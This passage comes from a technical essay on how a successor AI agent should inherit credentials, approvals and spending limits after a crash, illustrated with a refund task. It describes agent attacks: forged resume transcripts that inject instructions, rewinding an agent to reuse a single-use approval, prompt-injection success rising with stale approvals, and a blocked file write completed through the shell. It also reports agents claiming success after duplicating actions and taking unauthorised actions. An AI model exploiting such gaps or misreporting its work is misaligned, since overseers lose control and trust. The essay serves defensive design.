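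File systems and databases use delegation tokens instead. Cloudera, which sells Hadoop software, describes how a user logs in to a service, gets a token and passes it to a job, which can then act on the user's behalf. Each token must be renewed regularly and has a maximum lifetime. By default, tokens for Hadoop's file system must be renewed every 24 hours and last at most seven days, according to Apache's *YARN security*.

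After a crash, YARN starts the new attempt with the tokens from the original submission and replaces only the one that the machines need to fetch the program's files. Apache Spark's *SPARK-27515* reports a long-running job whose new attempt failed because its copied token had expired. Spark's *Driver restart fails if it happens after 7 days from app submission* describes a similar failure, which the developers fixed in version 2.4.0. These failures did no harm beyond stopping work, but a copied token that was no longer wanted and had not yet expired would have kept working.

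A job that runs for weeks therefore needs a way to get new tokens. One way is to use a keytab, a file containing a long-term login key. If every part of the job has the keytab, malicious code in any part can use it. The key is less exposed if only the application master logs in with it and gives the other parts short-lived tokens. But those parts may still be able to read the stored copy of the keytab, and if that copy is deleted, YARN cannot restart the application master after a failure. Alternatively, a program outside the job can get new tokens and send them in. Apache Hadoop suggests this may be the only method a strict operations team accepts. For agents, Anthropic's vault similarly keeps the long-term secret away from the code that the model writes.

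Kubernetes, a system for running programs in containers, separates identity from credentials more completely. It groups containers into pods, and a controller replaces a lost pod using a template. The template names a service account, which is an identity for software, and administrators attach permissions to that account. The replacement pod uses the same account but gets a new short-lived token tied to the new pod. The Kubernetes server rejects the old token after the old pod is deleted. It also checks the account's current permissions on every request, so the replacement lacks any permission that an administrator removed during the outage. An outside service that checks only the token's signature and expiry date may accept the old token until it expires.

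In both systems the role persists and the replacement gets at least some new credentials. The old credentials should also stop working, but YARN does not guarantee this. An application may cancel its delegation tokens when it finishes, but a crashed application can't, so its tokens can remain valid until they expire. The fencing described earlier solves this problem for services that support it.

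Both systems normally restart the same program, so it makes sense to give the replacement the same role. But a successor agent may run a different model or start with a history that someone has tampered with, and its role doesn't indicate whether either is the case.

### Three tests for a permission policy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file for its debugging output. One user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the file. The compiler was acting for both the system and the user, and it had no way to specify whose permission it was using for each file.

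A takeover can create the same confusion. Suppose a support worker may restart failed jobs but may not pay refunds. The worker adds a customer to the list of unpaid refunds and restarts the agent. The successor holds the company's payment credential, so it pays the refund.

An attacker could also exploit the saved history. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and all three loaded a forged transcript record as a user message when they resumed. Anyone who can edit the saved file could therefore give the successor instructions that appear to come from the manager. The experiments tested whether the agents had protection against forged records and did not measure how often an attack would succeed.

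Zhou and Zhang separate information that helps an agent make a permitted choice from information that gives permission. If the user has authorised Alice as a recipient, the agent can use a trusted directory to identify her, but an instruction in a retrieved document to copy in Bob does not authorise him. Likewise, the successor can use the transcript to work out which refunds remain, but should not use it to determine what it may pay.

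A permission policy should also cope with two other situations:

- **A withdrawn grant:** the manager cancels the refund order after the last checkpoint, so the restored history still contains it.
- **A less trusted successor:** the usual model is unavailable, and the operator switches to a cheaper one. In Xu and colleagues' tests, agents on a cheaper model took far more of the actions reserved for the user.

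### Four policies compared

**Copying the predecessor's credentials** is the easiest policy, and a similar one is common when one agent starts another. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), child agents in Claude Code inherit their parent's permission mode, and members of an agent team start with their leader's. In a takeover, copying also passes on any access that the predecessor should already have lost.

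**Re-issuing by role**, as Kubernetes does, gives the successor a new credential for the "refund agent" role, with whatever permissions that role has now. But the role may also cover July's refunds, or every refund the company makes, which is more than this task needs.

**Deriving a narrower credential from the original grant** limits the successor to the 40 refunds. The new credential should be based on the manager's grant, not on the predecessor's credential, which may have been too broad, or narrow for a reason that no longer applies, such as a limit set for a small model that a more capable one has replaced.

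**Asking the person again** draws on what they know now, but they may not examine every request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. The low figure does not prove carelessness, since most of those requests may have been harmless. Still, the gap is a reason to ask one question about the whole takeover, stating the remaining refunds and the new model, instead of a separate question for each payment.

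| Policy | Confused deputy | Grant withdrawn after the checkpoint | Less trusted successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the credentials | Can misuse all the predecessor's access | May keep working until the credential expires | Gets full access |
| Re-issue by role | Can misuse everything the role allows | Misses the change if the role itself still exists | Gets full access unless the role depends on the model |
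| Derive from the grant | Can pay only the listed refunds | Safe if the issuer checks that the grant is still in force | Safe if the issuer adds a limit for the model |
| Ask again | Depends on whether the person notices the added customer | Depends on whether the person knows about the change | Depends on whether the person knows which model is running |

Deriving the credential from the grant does best, but only if the issuer also checks facts that the grant does not contain.

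### Old permissions and new content

*Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) describes a related problem, the "new enemy" problem, in the system Google uses to check permissions across its services. Alice removes Bob from the list of people who can read a document, then asks Charlie to add new text. If the system checks Bob's next request against a copy of the list from before the removal, Bob can read text that Charlie added after Bob lost access.

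The old list, which includes Bob, and the newer text were each valid at some point. The error is combining them, which gives Bob access that nobody intended.

Zanzibar prevents the problem by checking permissions against data at least as recent as the latest change to the content. When someone saves a new version of the document, the application gets a token that encodes a timestamp and stores the token with that version. Later checks on that version must use permission data at least as recent as the token's timestamp. The data need not be the latest, so the system can often answer quickly from a nearby copy. The method depends on timestamps that reflect the true order of changes, which Google's database provides.

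A successor restored with the permissions in its checkpoint can break this rule. Suppose the company removes the refund agent's access to a folder at 2 p.m., and staff then add new customers' bank details to it. A successor with permissions from the 1 p.m. checkpoint can read those details, which its predecessor never had permission to see. Restoring the folder to its 1 p.m. contents as well would make it consistent with the permissions, but the company would not accept losing the new records.

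Payments need a stricter check. Each payment the successor makes is a new action, so permission data from any earlier time may be out of date. The harness should therefore check the current policy before each payment, not just at the takeover.

### A rule for the successor

The successor should be able to take only the actions that four conditions all allow:

*P* = *G* ∩ *C* ∩ *M* ∩ *R*

*P* is the set of actions the successor may take, and the symbol ∩ means that an action must belong to every set.

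- *G* contains the actions that the original grant allows. It is empty if the manager has withdrawn the grant.
- *C* contains the actions that current policy allows.
- *M* contains the actions within the successor's own ceiling, the most that the operator would trust this model and setup to do on any task.
- *R* contains the actions that belong to the unfinished part of the task.

Suppose the company now bans automatic payments to cards that customers added within the last day, and the operator limits the cheaper successor to $150 per payment.

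| Proposed payment | Grant | Current policy | Ceiling | Unfinished | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund 11 again, $100 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Refund 18, $90 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refund 26, $110, to a card added today | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refund 35, $180 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A 41st customer, $60 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The grant should specify each customer, amount and card, and the harness should store the grant outside the transcript. Someone who forges a message could then delay or reorder refunds, but couldn't add a customer or redirect money. The successor also couldn't split refund 35 into two $90 payments to get around its ceiling, because the grant doesn't include those payments. For refund 17, *R* contains only the stored request with its original key, since the first attempt may have succeeded.

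The rule covers only permissions, so the hold still blocks refund 23 even if it belongs to all four sets. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a design called AgentBound that combines such requirements. It checks every action against the agent's delegated authorisation, the owner's rules, and a description of what the action does on the receiving site. Each check returns "permit", "review" or "deny", and the most restrictive result applies. A person's approval can satisfy a review, but it can't permit an action that the delegated authorisation forbids. A manager who wants the successor to pay a 41st customer therefore has to change the grant.

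The system must also enforce the whole rule. The set *E* of actions that the credential and the surrounding checks actually allow must be a subset of *P*. In a counterexample from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but issues a credential that covers sending any mail, so the mail service can validate the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob. Similarly, a credential for "paying refunds" would let refund 35 through. If the payment service can't enforce the narrower limits, the harness has to enforce them before the request leaves.

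Every route to the payment service needs to pass the same check, because a check in one tool may not block the same action through another. In the *Ring-0 by Default* experiments, a coding agent's file tool refused to write a file, but the same write succeeded through the command line.

### When permission depends on earlier actions

*R* changes with every payment, so a credential issued at the start of a takeover soon permits too much. Zhou and Zhang point out that a valid credential does not show that an action is still authorised. Another agent may have used up the task's limit, an earlier attempt may have completed the action, or someone may have withdrawn the grant.

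In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates the purchase to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but together they can buy two. A takeover has the same flaw if the operator gives the successor a credential for refunds 17 to 40 while the predecessor's credential still works. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which an agent reserves an action before taking it. Checking that the action is available and reserving it must happen as one indivisible step, for the same reason as the database check on refund 23's hold.

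The record should also show which version of the grant authorised each request. If the manager withdraws the grant while the outcome of refund 17 is unknown, the harness must not resend the request, even with the original key, because *G* is now empty. The withdrawal does not cancel the first request or show whether it succeeded, so the record has to keep refund 17 as "possibly paid, under version 1 of the grant" until the payment service confirms what happened.

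Withdrawing access doesn't erase what the predecessor has already read. If the company removes the agent's access to customer records, the successor can't open them, but the transcript may still contain names and card details. The harness therefore has to restrict or remove that material before the successor sees it.

The same problem arises when the successor runs on another company's model, even if nobody has withdrawn any permissions. Sending the transcript to that company discloses everything in it. Zhou and Zhang distinguish permission to read a record from permission to send it to an outside service. An operator who plans to switch providers during an outage should decide beforehand which parts of the history the new provider may receive.

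### Keeping unattended work going

This rule can halt unattended work. If the refund agent crashes at 3 a.m. and its credential has expired, its successor may have to wait for the manager to arrive. Missing approvals can also block unattended runs of Claude Code. According to Anthropic, a run started with `claude -p` and no chosen permission mode begins in Manual mode, in which a person reviews most actions. Since nobody is there, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval, unless the operator has set up a rule or program to approve it. An operator who finds the work stopped every morning may instead give the agent a broad, long-lived credential, which is worse than having no rule.

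Kaul and colleagues propose standing delegation, which separates a person's long-term consent from the credential an agent uses. They designed it for agents that run on a schedule:

1. The owner signs a standing delegation. It names the agent, the widest scope it may have, how often it runs and when the arrangement ends. Nobody can use this document to act on an outside service.
2. Before each run, the system fetches the owner's current rules.
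3. It then issues a short-lived task credential. The credential identifies the task, has a scope no wider than the standing delegation and refers to the exact version of the rules.
4. The credential expires soon afterwards, and the next run needs a new one.

An operator could treat a takeover as a new run. Once the predecessor's credential has stopped working, the system would fetch the current policy, apply the successor's permission ceiling and issue a credential for the unfinished refunds. The manager would not need to be available during the takeover, having already agreed to the task and the conditions for a replacement.

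After someone cancels the standing delegation, a task credential with a lifetime of *L* can keep working for up to *L* if services check only its signature and expiry date. A shorter lifetime reduces that delay but makes agents more dependent on the issuing service. If that service is down for longer than *L*, every agent loses its access, much as Amazon's server leases expired during the DynamoDB outage.

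The standing delegation is also a target for attackers, because anyone who can get the system to issue task credentials can use the delegated authority. AgentBound assumes that the signing keys and the checking program are secure and that no action bypasses the checks. Kaul and colleagues have published the design and a plan for testing it, but no test results.

Some work will still stop. The successor in the example can't pay refunds 26 or 35 overnight, and it has to ask about any refund above $200. It can pay the others and leave a list for the morning, so the rule usually just delays a few refunds.

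### What coding agents do on resuming

Coding agents already have to decide which permissions survive an interruption. In Claude Code, the main setting is the permission mode. The options include Manual mode and an auto mode that uses a classifier. In plan mode, Claude researches and proposes changes but generally can't edit the source files until someone approves the plan. The `bypassPermissions` mode removes nearly all prompts, but explicit "deny" rules still apply.

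As of November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, the permissions of a resumed session depended on both its previous permission mode and how the user resumed it.

| Mode when the session ended | Resumed directly in a terminal | Chosen from the list of saved sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Usually plan | Usually plan |
| Manual | Manual, unless a settings file specifies another default | The mode of a new session |
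| Auto | Auto, if the account still meets the requirements | The mode of a new session |
| `bypassPermissions` | The mode of a new session | The mode of a new session |

Consistent with the rule above, Claude Code does not restore `bypassPermissions`, the most permissive mode, just because the old session had it. It restores auto mode only after checking the current requirements, including the organisation's policy. The model can also limit the successor's permissions, because a new session starts in Manual if auto mode does not support its model. If an administrator turns auto mode off, a running session leaves it when the new setting arrives. Before version 2.1.251, the session kept auto mode until it ended.

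Manual mode is less protected when a session is resumed. A user may have chosen it to review every action in a delicate task. If the user reopens that session from the list, Claude Code starts it in the mode a new session would use, which in recent versions is auto by default. The resumed session can therefore act more freely than the original.

A session's mode can be restored without its individual grants, which follow a different rule. In spring 2026, Claude Code kept a user's single-session permissions in memory only and deliberately did not restore them on resuming, to avoid carrying old decisions into changed circumstances. According to the November documentation, a copy of a session started in a separate process also does not receive the original's "Allow for this session" grants.

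In their October 2026 paper, Li and colleagues report that when Claude Code resumes, it keeps scheduled tasks but not the permission mode. Anthropic's November documentation describes different behavior for direct resumes in a terminal, possibly because the version or way of resuming was different. If scheduled tasks are kept but the permission mode is not, a task that a user scheduled under one mode may later run under another.

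Other products keep more of the old permission settings. In OpenClaw, changing the default permission mode does not affect modes already saved with existing sessions, so an administrator who tightens the default may have to change those sessions separately.

In *Cursor cli*, a support thread about the coding tool Cursor, a user describes starting a session in "ask" mode, in which the agent answers questions but can't change files. The user later resumed the session without requesting that mode and told the agent to write a file. The agent refused because it was still in ask mode. Cursor's staff called this a bug in the May 2026 version. The program had loaded the saved mode, and the command-line option for setting the mode had no value for returning to normal operation.

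For a takeover, Cursor's accidental behaviour is close to the right default, since a restriction should last until someone with the authority to lift it does so. There also has to be a proper way to lift it. Cursor's staff first suggested starting a new session, which removes the restriction but also loses the history. They later explained that a user can open the old session interactively, change its mode and save it. An unattended successor should not be able to start a new session or change the mode to free itself from the restriction.

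## Handling approvals and spending limits already partly used

A restriction should still apply after a successor takes over, but an approval for one action should expire once an agent has carried out that action. However, a successor that resumes from the checkpoint inherits the manager's approval of refund 12 ($320), even though the predecessor has already used it.

If the harness derives its idempotency keys from the refund numbers, the payment service won't pay refund 12 twice. But the key doesn't stop the successor from applying the approval to a different refund. Suppose the manager's message in the transcript was only "yes, that large refund is fine". The successor might take it to cover refund 28, for $260, which nobody has approved. Refund 28 has its own key, so the payment service would pay it.

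### A used approval that comes back

Zheng and colleagues call this failure Authority Resurrection. In their scenario, an employee asks an agent to delete one customer's data. A manager approves, and the agent receives a single-use token, which it uses for the deletion. The employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. The restored agent holds the token again and has no memory of using it.

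When the server checked only the token's digital signature, it accepted both of the researchers' attempts to reuse a token. When it also kept a record of used tokens, it refused every reuse. Two attempts with one model and a simulated approval service can't show how often this happens, but the reuse clearly succeeded because a genuine signature remains valid after the token is used. The token should also have named the customer, so that it couldn't authorise a different deletion even before its first use.

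Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and access keys. According to the report, a single-use token that someone had used to create a snapshot reappeared in the restored database, and nobody could revoke it. HashiCorp warns in its restore instructions that a snapshot overwrites the present state, including the temporary administrator token created for the restore. This is only one report, but it shows that the problem can occur without a language model, and that keeping the record of use on a server is not enough if someone later restores the server.

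Recording used tokens leaves another gap, because one confirmation can still produce two payments. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, describe a user who confirms one $500 transfer. The transfer succeeds, but the reply gets lost and the agent asks for authorisation again. An issuer that tracks only tokens then creates a new single-use token, which pays for a second transfer.

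Their remedy, CapLease, counts uses of the confirmation itself. Its ledger allows one record per pair of action and confirmation, so a repeated request returns the existing record. Starting a new agent or session does not create a new approval. They also built a version that keeps the details on the server and gives the agent only a reference. It protected equally well, so the protection depends more on the lasting record than on the form of the token.

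### When to record the use

If the harness records that an approval has been used only after the payment, a crash between the two steps leaves the approval looking unused. If it records the use first, a crash can leave the approval marked as used when the customer hasn't been paid.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both orders, acting first and recording first, in *Safe to Resume?*. They used 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between the action and its record each time. Recovery repeated or skipped the action in 90 workflows when the action came first, and in 93 when the record came first. Neither order solves the problem, but these are not everyday failure rates because the researchers placed each failure at the worst possible moment.

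CapLease adds a "prepared" state between "issued" and "committed". A use begins as issued, becomes prepared before the request goes out, and becomes committed when a receipt arrives. Only one agent can move a use from issued to prepared. If a successor finds a prepared use, it repeats the request with the same idempotency key. For refund 12, the successor would find a committed use in the ledger, whatever its checkpoint contained.

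CapLease lets recovery continue even if the approver withdraws consent after the use is prepared. An operator who wants a withdrawal to block retries, as in the rule for withdrawn grants, should have the successor look up the payment instead of resending it.

Some services accept no key. For these, *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) lets a successor reserve another attempt only if the provider has certified that the first attempt had no effect and has blocked it from taking effect later.

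### Counters that only rise

All these methods need a ledger that never returns to an earlier state. Designers of trusted hardware, which protects a program even from the machine's owner, faced the same requirement.

Suppose a device allows ten wrong passwords and stores the number of attempts in an encrypted file. A thief can't edit the file but can copy it, make nine guesses and put the copy back. The old file is genuine, so checking its signature doesn't help. One solution is a counter in protected memory that can only increase. The device writes the counter's current value into each saved state and rejects any state whose value is lower than the counter's.

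Zheng and colleagues cite two systems for this kind of protection. Memoir (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) keeps a short summary of the program's past requests in protected memory and updates it with each new request. ROTE (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) has several machines keep counters for one another, so resetting one machine doesn't reset its count.

According to Zheng and colleagues, this work assumes that programs are deterministic, but agents are not. Rejecting every old state would also defeat the purpose of a checkpoint, so the rule for agents should cover only used approvals and spending totals.

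The operator can number the ledger's entries and keep the latest number somewhere that restoring the ledger won't overwrite. If a restored ledger ends at a lower number, the harness should stop all spending until someone has rebuilt the missing entries from the payment service's records.

### The spending limit

A spending total in a checkpoint has the same weakness as an approval. The table assumes that refund 17 went through before the crash, that refund 23 later passes its check, and that the harness uses no idempotency keys.

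| Moment | Total in the restored counter | Money paid out |
|---|---|---|
| The successor takes over | $1,100 | $2,020 |
| It has paid refunds 11 to 17 again | $2,020 | $2,940 |
| It has paid refunds 18 to 40 | $4,800 | $5,720 |

The company is $720 over its limit, and the counter has not triggered an alert. The payment service or a ledger outside the checkpoint should hold the total, so that the successor starts from the real figure.

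This would enforce the limit but would not prevent duplicates. If the successor paid refunds 11 to 17 again, only $2,060 would be left for refunds worth $2,780, and some customers would get nothing. The operator also needs idempotency keys.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple rule for such a ledger. Let *B* be the limit. The ledger checks and reserves the amount of each payment in one indivisible step, and accepts the reservation only if

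reserved + committed ≤ *B*

still holds afterwards. When a payment goes through, its amount moves from "reserved" to "committed", which leaves the sum unchanged. Committed spending can therefore never exceed *B*, however many agents or retries there are. The proof assumes that the ledger is available, that its accounts are honest, and that someone eventually resolves each payment's outcome.

Refund 17 has no known outcome yet. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show why a timeout must not release its $120. In their example, two agents may each make one paid request. Both send their requests, but the reply to the first agent gets lost, so a controller declares that agent dead and returns its allowance to the shared budget. The second agent uses that allowance for another request, and then the first agent's request goes through,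 so the agents have made three paid requests on a budget for two.

Zhu and Wang's ledger keeps uncertain spending in a separate category. At the takeover, the refund task's $5,000 would be split into $1,900 committed, $120 uncertain and $2,980 available. The other refunds need $2,780, so the successor can continue while the $120 is unresolved. The $120 becomes available again only with authoritative proof that no payment happened and a fence that blocks a late one. If nobody can ever establish the outcome, the ledger writes off the $120 so that no agent can spend it. Zhu and Wang tested the design with formal models and local databases, not with real payment providers.

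The successor's work also has to count as part of the original task. The rule in *Access Control for Agentic AI* limits each task separately, so if the harness registers the successor's work as a new task with its own $5,000, the two agents could spend $10,000 between them. An overall budget covering all the manager's tasks would also prevent this.

Reserving too much in advance causes the opposite problem. In *TrustBound* (2026), a design for agent payments, an agent claims $300 of a $500 travel budget before it starts work. If the operator then retires that allowance, the $300 stays reserved because the agent may have spent it, and *TrustBound* has no automatic way to reclaim it. If the predecessor had claimed the whole $5,000 in advance, its successor could not pay anyone until someone had settled the accounts. Reserving money for one refund at a time leaves only $120 in doubt.

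### Unused approvals that no longer fit

An approval can also go out of date before anyone uses it. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how eight coding agents store a user's approvals. They traced each agent's code from the user's choice to the later check, then tested which new actions a stored approval allowed.

Four of the agents stored permissions that later tasks could reuse. OpenCode stored the exact command, Codex the beginning of the command, Gemini CLI only the command's name, and Goose only the name of the tool. A user who let Gemini CLI run `chmod` to change one file's access settings could therefore have also approved later `chmod` commands on other files. In the Codex example, the stored rule didn't include the task, the project or the reason for the approval.

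The researchers then measured how many future actions would run without a prompt that a new user would have seen. With Goose's rules, all of them did after a single harmless task. With Gemini CLI's rules, 12 percent did after one task and 84 percent after 64. After 64 tasks, the share was 12 percent with Codex's rules and 11 percent with OpenCode's.

To test whether this makes attacks easier, they used 508 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads text containing a planted malicious instruction. They ran six models with approvals from up to 64 earlier harmless tasks. A software layer blocked any action that still needed approval.

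No attack succeeded without earlier approvals. Once approvals from 64 tasks had accumulated, attacks succeeded in 11.4 to 35.1 percent of cases for four of the six models. The other two, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5, rarely or never attempted the harmful action, and their attack success rates stayed near zero. As approvals accumulated, more of the harmful actions that models attempted ran without an approval prompt, but models did not generally attempt more of them.

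The next table gives the success rates for the four affected models after 64 tasks.

| What an earlier approval covers | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Any use of the same tool | 11.4–35.1% |
| The same tool within a wider scope, such as one email domain | 1.6–11.6% |
| The same tool and exactly the same resource | 1.2–3.9% |
| Nothing outside the task it was given for | 0% |

The zero follows from the design because none of the harmful actions were part of the user's current task. The third row is more informative because it shows that even a narrow approval can be misused in a later task.

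Zhang and colleagues also tested Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose directly, in 55 cases where an approved command stayed the same but something it relied on had changed, such as the contents of a script. Earlier approvals raised the success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points. The researchers chose cases where the change would take effect and collected the necessary approvals beforehand, so this figure does not describe ordinary use.

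These approvals are stored outside the conversation, so an operator who distrusts the old transcript and starts a successor without it may still give the successor every permission its predecessor collected.

Similar mistakes have reached users. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all describing flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, the program did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after a change, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concerned OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence about agents in general.

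One remedy is to end an approval when the reason for it ends. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes Portico, which gives a coding agent temporary access to an extra file and revokes that access once the relevant tests pass. Portico refused all ten later attempts to reuse such access, while a comparison system that granted the same access but never revoked it allowed all ten. Both systems completed the tasks equally well.

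### What an approval record should contain

Suppose the manager approved refund 33, for $240, just before the crash. The checkpoint doesn't contain this approval, so the successor can learn of it only from a record kept elsewhere.

| Field | Entry for refund 33 |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Pay refund 33 on the June list, $240, to the card used for the original order |
| Approver | The manager, with an identifier for this particular "yes" |
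| Expiry | 6 p.m. today |
| State when given | Claim accepted, no hold on the refund, version 3 of the refund policy |
| Uses | One allowed, none prepared or committed |
| Who may use it | The agent that currently holds this task |

When the successor takes over, the harness changes the last field to name it and leaves the count of uses alone.

Each approval's status has to stay together with the version it covers. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a support ticket that changes from version 7 to version 8 after approval 3. Someone gives approval 4 for version 8 and then withdraws it. If the software checks separately whether any approval is still in force and whether any approval matches version 8, both checks pass, even though no approval in force covers version 8.

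The recorded state should include only facts that mattered to the approver. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, models requested two changes to a ticket together, each approved for version 7. The first change created version 8, so the protected system refused the second. Similarly, if the approval for refund 33 depended on a version number for the whole refund list, paying refund 18 would cancel that approval.

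### When the successor must ask again

The successor can pay refund 33 without asking if everything in the record still holds. It must ask again if:

- the amount, card or customer has changed
- the approval has expired
- a fact in the recorded state has changed, for example because the company has reopened the claim
- the only evidence of the approval is a line in the old transcript

If the manager has withdrawn the approval, the successor should leave the refund unpaid unless the manager approves it again. If a payment may already have gone out, someone has to check whether it did before anyone asks for a new approval. Otherwise, the refund could be paid twice, with the manager's formal approval for the second payment.

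*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) examines whether an authorisation still holds after an agent's model, harness or memory changes. The model hardly matters for refund 33, because the approval fixes the amount and the card. It would matter if the manager had told the predecessor to "offer whatever seems fair, up to $300", because that instruction would have relied on the predecessor's judgement. A successor running another model should ask before using an approval like that.

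The harness or the payment service should make these checks at the moment of payment, because agents often miss changes. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which an approval, or something it depended on, changed partway through. The instructions allowed the models to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how often each model finished the task with an unauthorised action, out of 36 runs except where noted.

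| Model | No signal | Told of the change | Could check the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Agents couldn't discover some changes without a signal or a status tool, so the first column partly reflects missing information. Having a way to check helped only GPT-5.6 Sol substantially (last column), because the other models often didn't use it. The harness should therefore notify a successor of what changed while no agent was running. The check at payment is still necessary because a change can happen after that notice.

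### The cost of asking too often

Ending every approval with its task or its agent would be simple and safe, but people would have to approve the same routine actions repeatedly. After enough similar requests, they may approve the next one without reading it, in which case the approval provides no protection.

A person can instead give one approval that covers a limited range of actions. In an example from *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a user lets an agent search a folder of sales files, and the agent then reads a file there without asking. It has to ask again before opening a settings file that may contain passwords, and a fixed rule stops it from ever sending a private key outside the company. Zhou and Zhang similarly suggest grouping related operations into one clearly limited request.

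The request should also show what the action would add to earlier ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action acceptable on its own can complete something the user has forbidden. A $180 refund needs no approval under the $200 rule, but the manager might object if the same customer had already received $180 that day.

In the refund task, the harness would send the manager a single message at the takeover. The message would list the remaining refunds above $200, except refund 33 if its approval still holds, and mark any customer who has already received a payment. It would also state that $1,900 of spending is confirmed and another $120 is uncertain, so that the manager doesn't rely on the checkpoint's outdated total of $1,100 when approving the list.

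## Testing the procedure by causing failures

The refund agent's safeguards matter most in the few seconds around a failure, which ordinary tests rarely reach. A harness could pay thousands of test refunds correctly and still have a bug that appears only if the process dies between sending a request and recording the reply. Engineers therefore cause failures on purpose, a method called fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for on a live system.

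### How engineers test storage and databases

ALICE, a research tool, tests whether programs that save files recover correctly from a crash. It records a program's file operations, works out the states in which a crash could leave the disk, and runs the program's recovery on each one. There can be many such states because a file system may not write changes to disk in the order the program requested them. The same reordering can affect a harness that logs to ordinary files.

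Jepsen tests databases that run on several machines. Client programs read and write data while another program cuts network connections, pauses or kills processes, and changes clocks. Jepsen then checks whether a correct database could have produced the recorded results. If a client got no reply to a write, the check has to allow that the write may or may not have taken effect, as with refund 17.

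Developers of the FoundationDB database made heavy use of deterministic simulation, which runs a whole system inside one program with a simulated network, disks and clock. A single starting number fixes every random choice, so an engineer can repeat any failure exactly.

Tests with a live language model would not be that repeatable, but the harness can be tested with recorded model outputs. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, collected 96 model responses and replayed them through several versions of a harness. In 200 trials with either a repeated request or a crash after an action, the full harness never repeated an action, while each of three simpler versions repeated one in 117 trials.

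Xu then switched off the step in which the full harness queries the service to find out what happened. The harness still produced no duplicates, but the outcome stayed unknown in all 100 crashes that came after an action. A test that counted only duplicates would not have detected that the harness could not recover.

### Killing the agent at the right moment

Killing a process after a fixed number of seconds is unreliable because the process may be doing something different each time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) uses five kill points, from before work starts, through the uncertain gap around an outside action, to after the work is safely recorded as complete. To hit one of these points, the harness can pause at a marked place in its code and wait there to be killed.

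Khan (2026) used this method on agent frameworks in *Resume Means Resume*. A kill before an action left no actions in a separate ledger, while a kill after the action, or after the framework had recorded it, left one. These counts confirmed that each kill came at the intended point.

Pausing an agent does not test how it recovers from being killed. In Khan's tests, LangGraph did not repeat a finished task after an approval pause if it had saved the result, but after a forced kill it repeated the task even though the result was on disk.

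The test also needs proof that the fault occurred. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a fault injector that logs each fault in a separate record. Xu's first experiment had no such proof for its lost and delayed replies, so 500 trials on each of two operating systems counted as "unknown", and Xu had to run a new set of trials.

Every run should start from a fresh copy of the same saved state. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark for recovery from errors, checks restored database values and file fingerprints before the model may act. Its simulated user gives the successor agent new replies instead of replaying old ones, which matters because the successor may ask a different question.

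The tests should cover every model that might take over. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) has one model write the early part of a conversation and another write the final turn, then compares the result with a conversation that never changed models. Ordinary test scores are a poor guide to how well a model will take over. In *Recovery-Bench*, which starts agents from the state and history of failed runs, GPT-5 did much better relative to other models than it did from a clean start.

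### What to record

In the refund task, completion is a misleading measure of whether the successor acted correctly. A successor that pays refunds 11 to 17 twice and ignores the hold on refund 23 completes the task, while one that correctly leaves refund 23 unpaid does not. In the ARGUS study, most agents that continued without a required protection still finished the task. The agent's own report is also unreliable, since agents in Li's LIMBO tests usually reported success even after duplicating an action.

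For each run, the tester should instead record:

- every payment, in a ledger that belongs to the simulated payment service and that neither the harness nor the agent can change
- the instructions and pending conditions in the successor's context just before its first action
- every action the successor attempted against them, including those the harness blocked
- every credential and approval it used, and how many times

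The second and third records together help locate a fault. If the hold on refund 23 is missing from the context and the successor tries to pay, the handover probably failed. If the hold is there and the successor tries anyway, the model ignored it, and better notes may not help. If the hold is missing but the successor doesn't try, the run caused no harm, but the handover still failed.

Approvals need their own record because a payment ledger can be correct even when an approval has been used twice. Khan points out that this can happen when two processes each use the same approval but a duplicate check lets only one action through. In tests without such a check, several processes resumed the same waiting approval at once, and all of them carried out the approved action in 36 of 40 setups.

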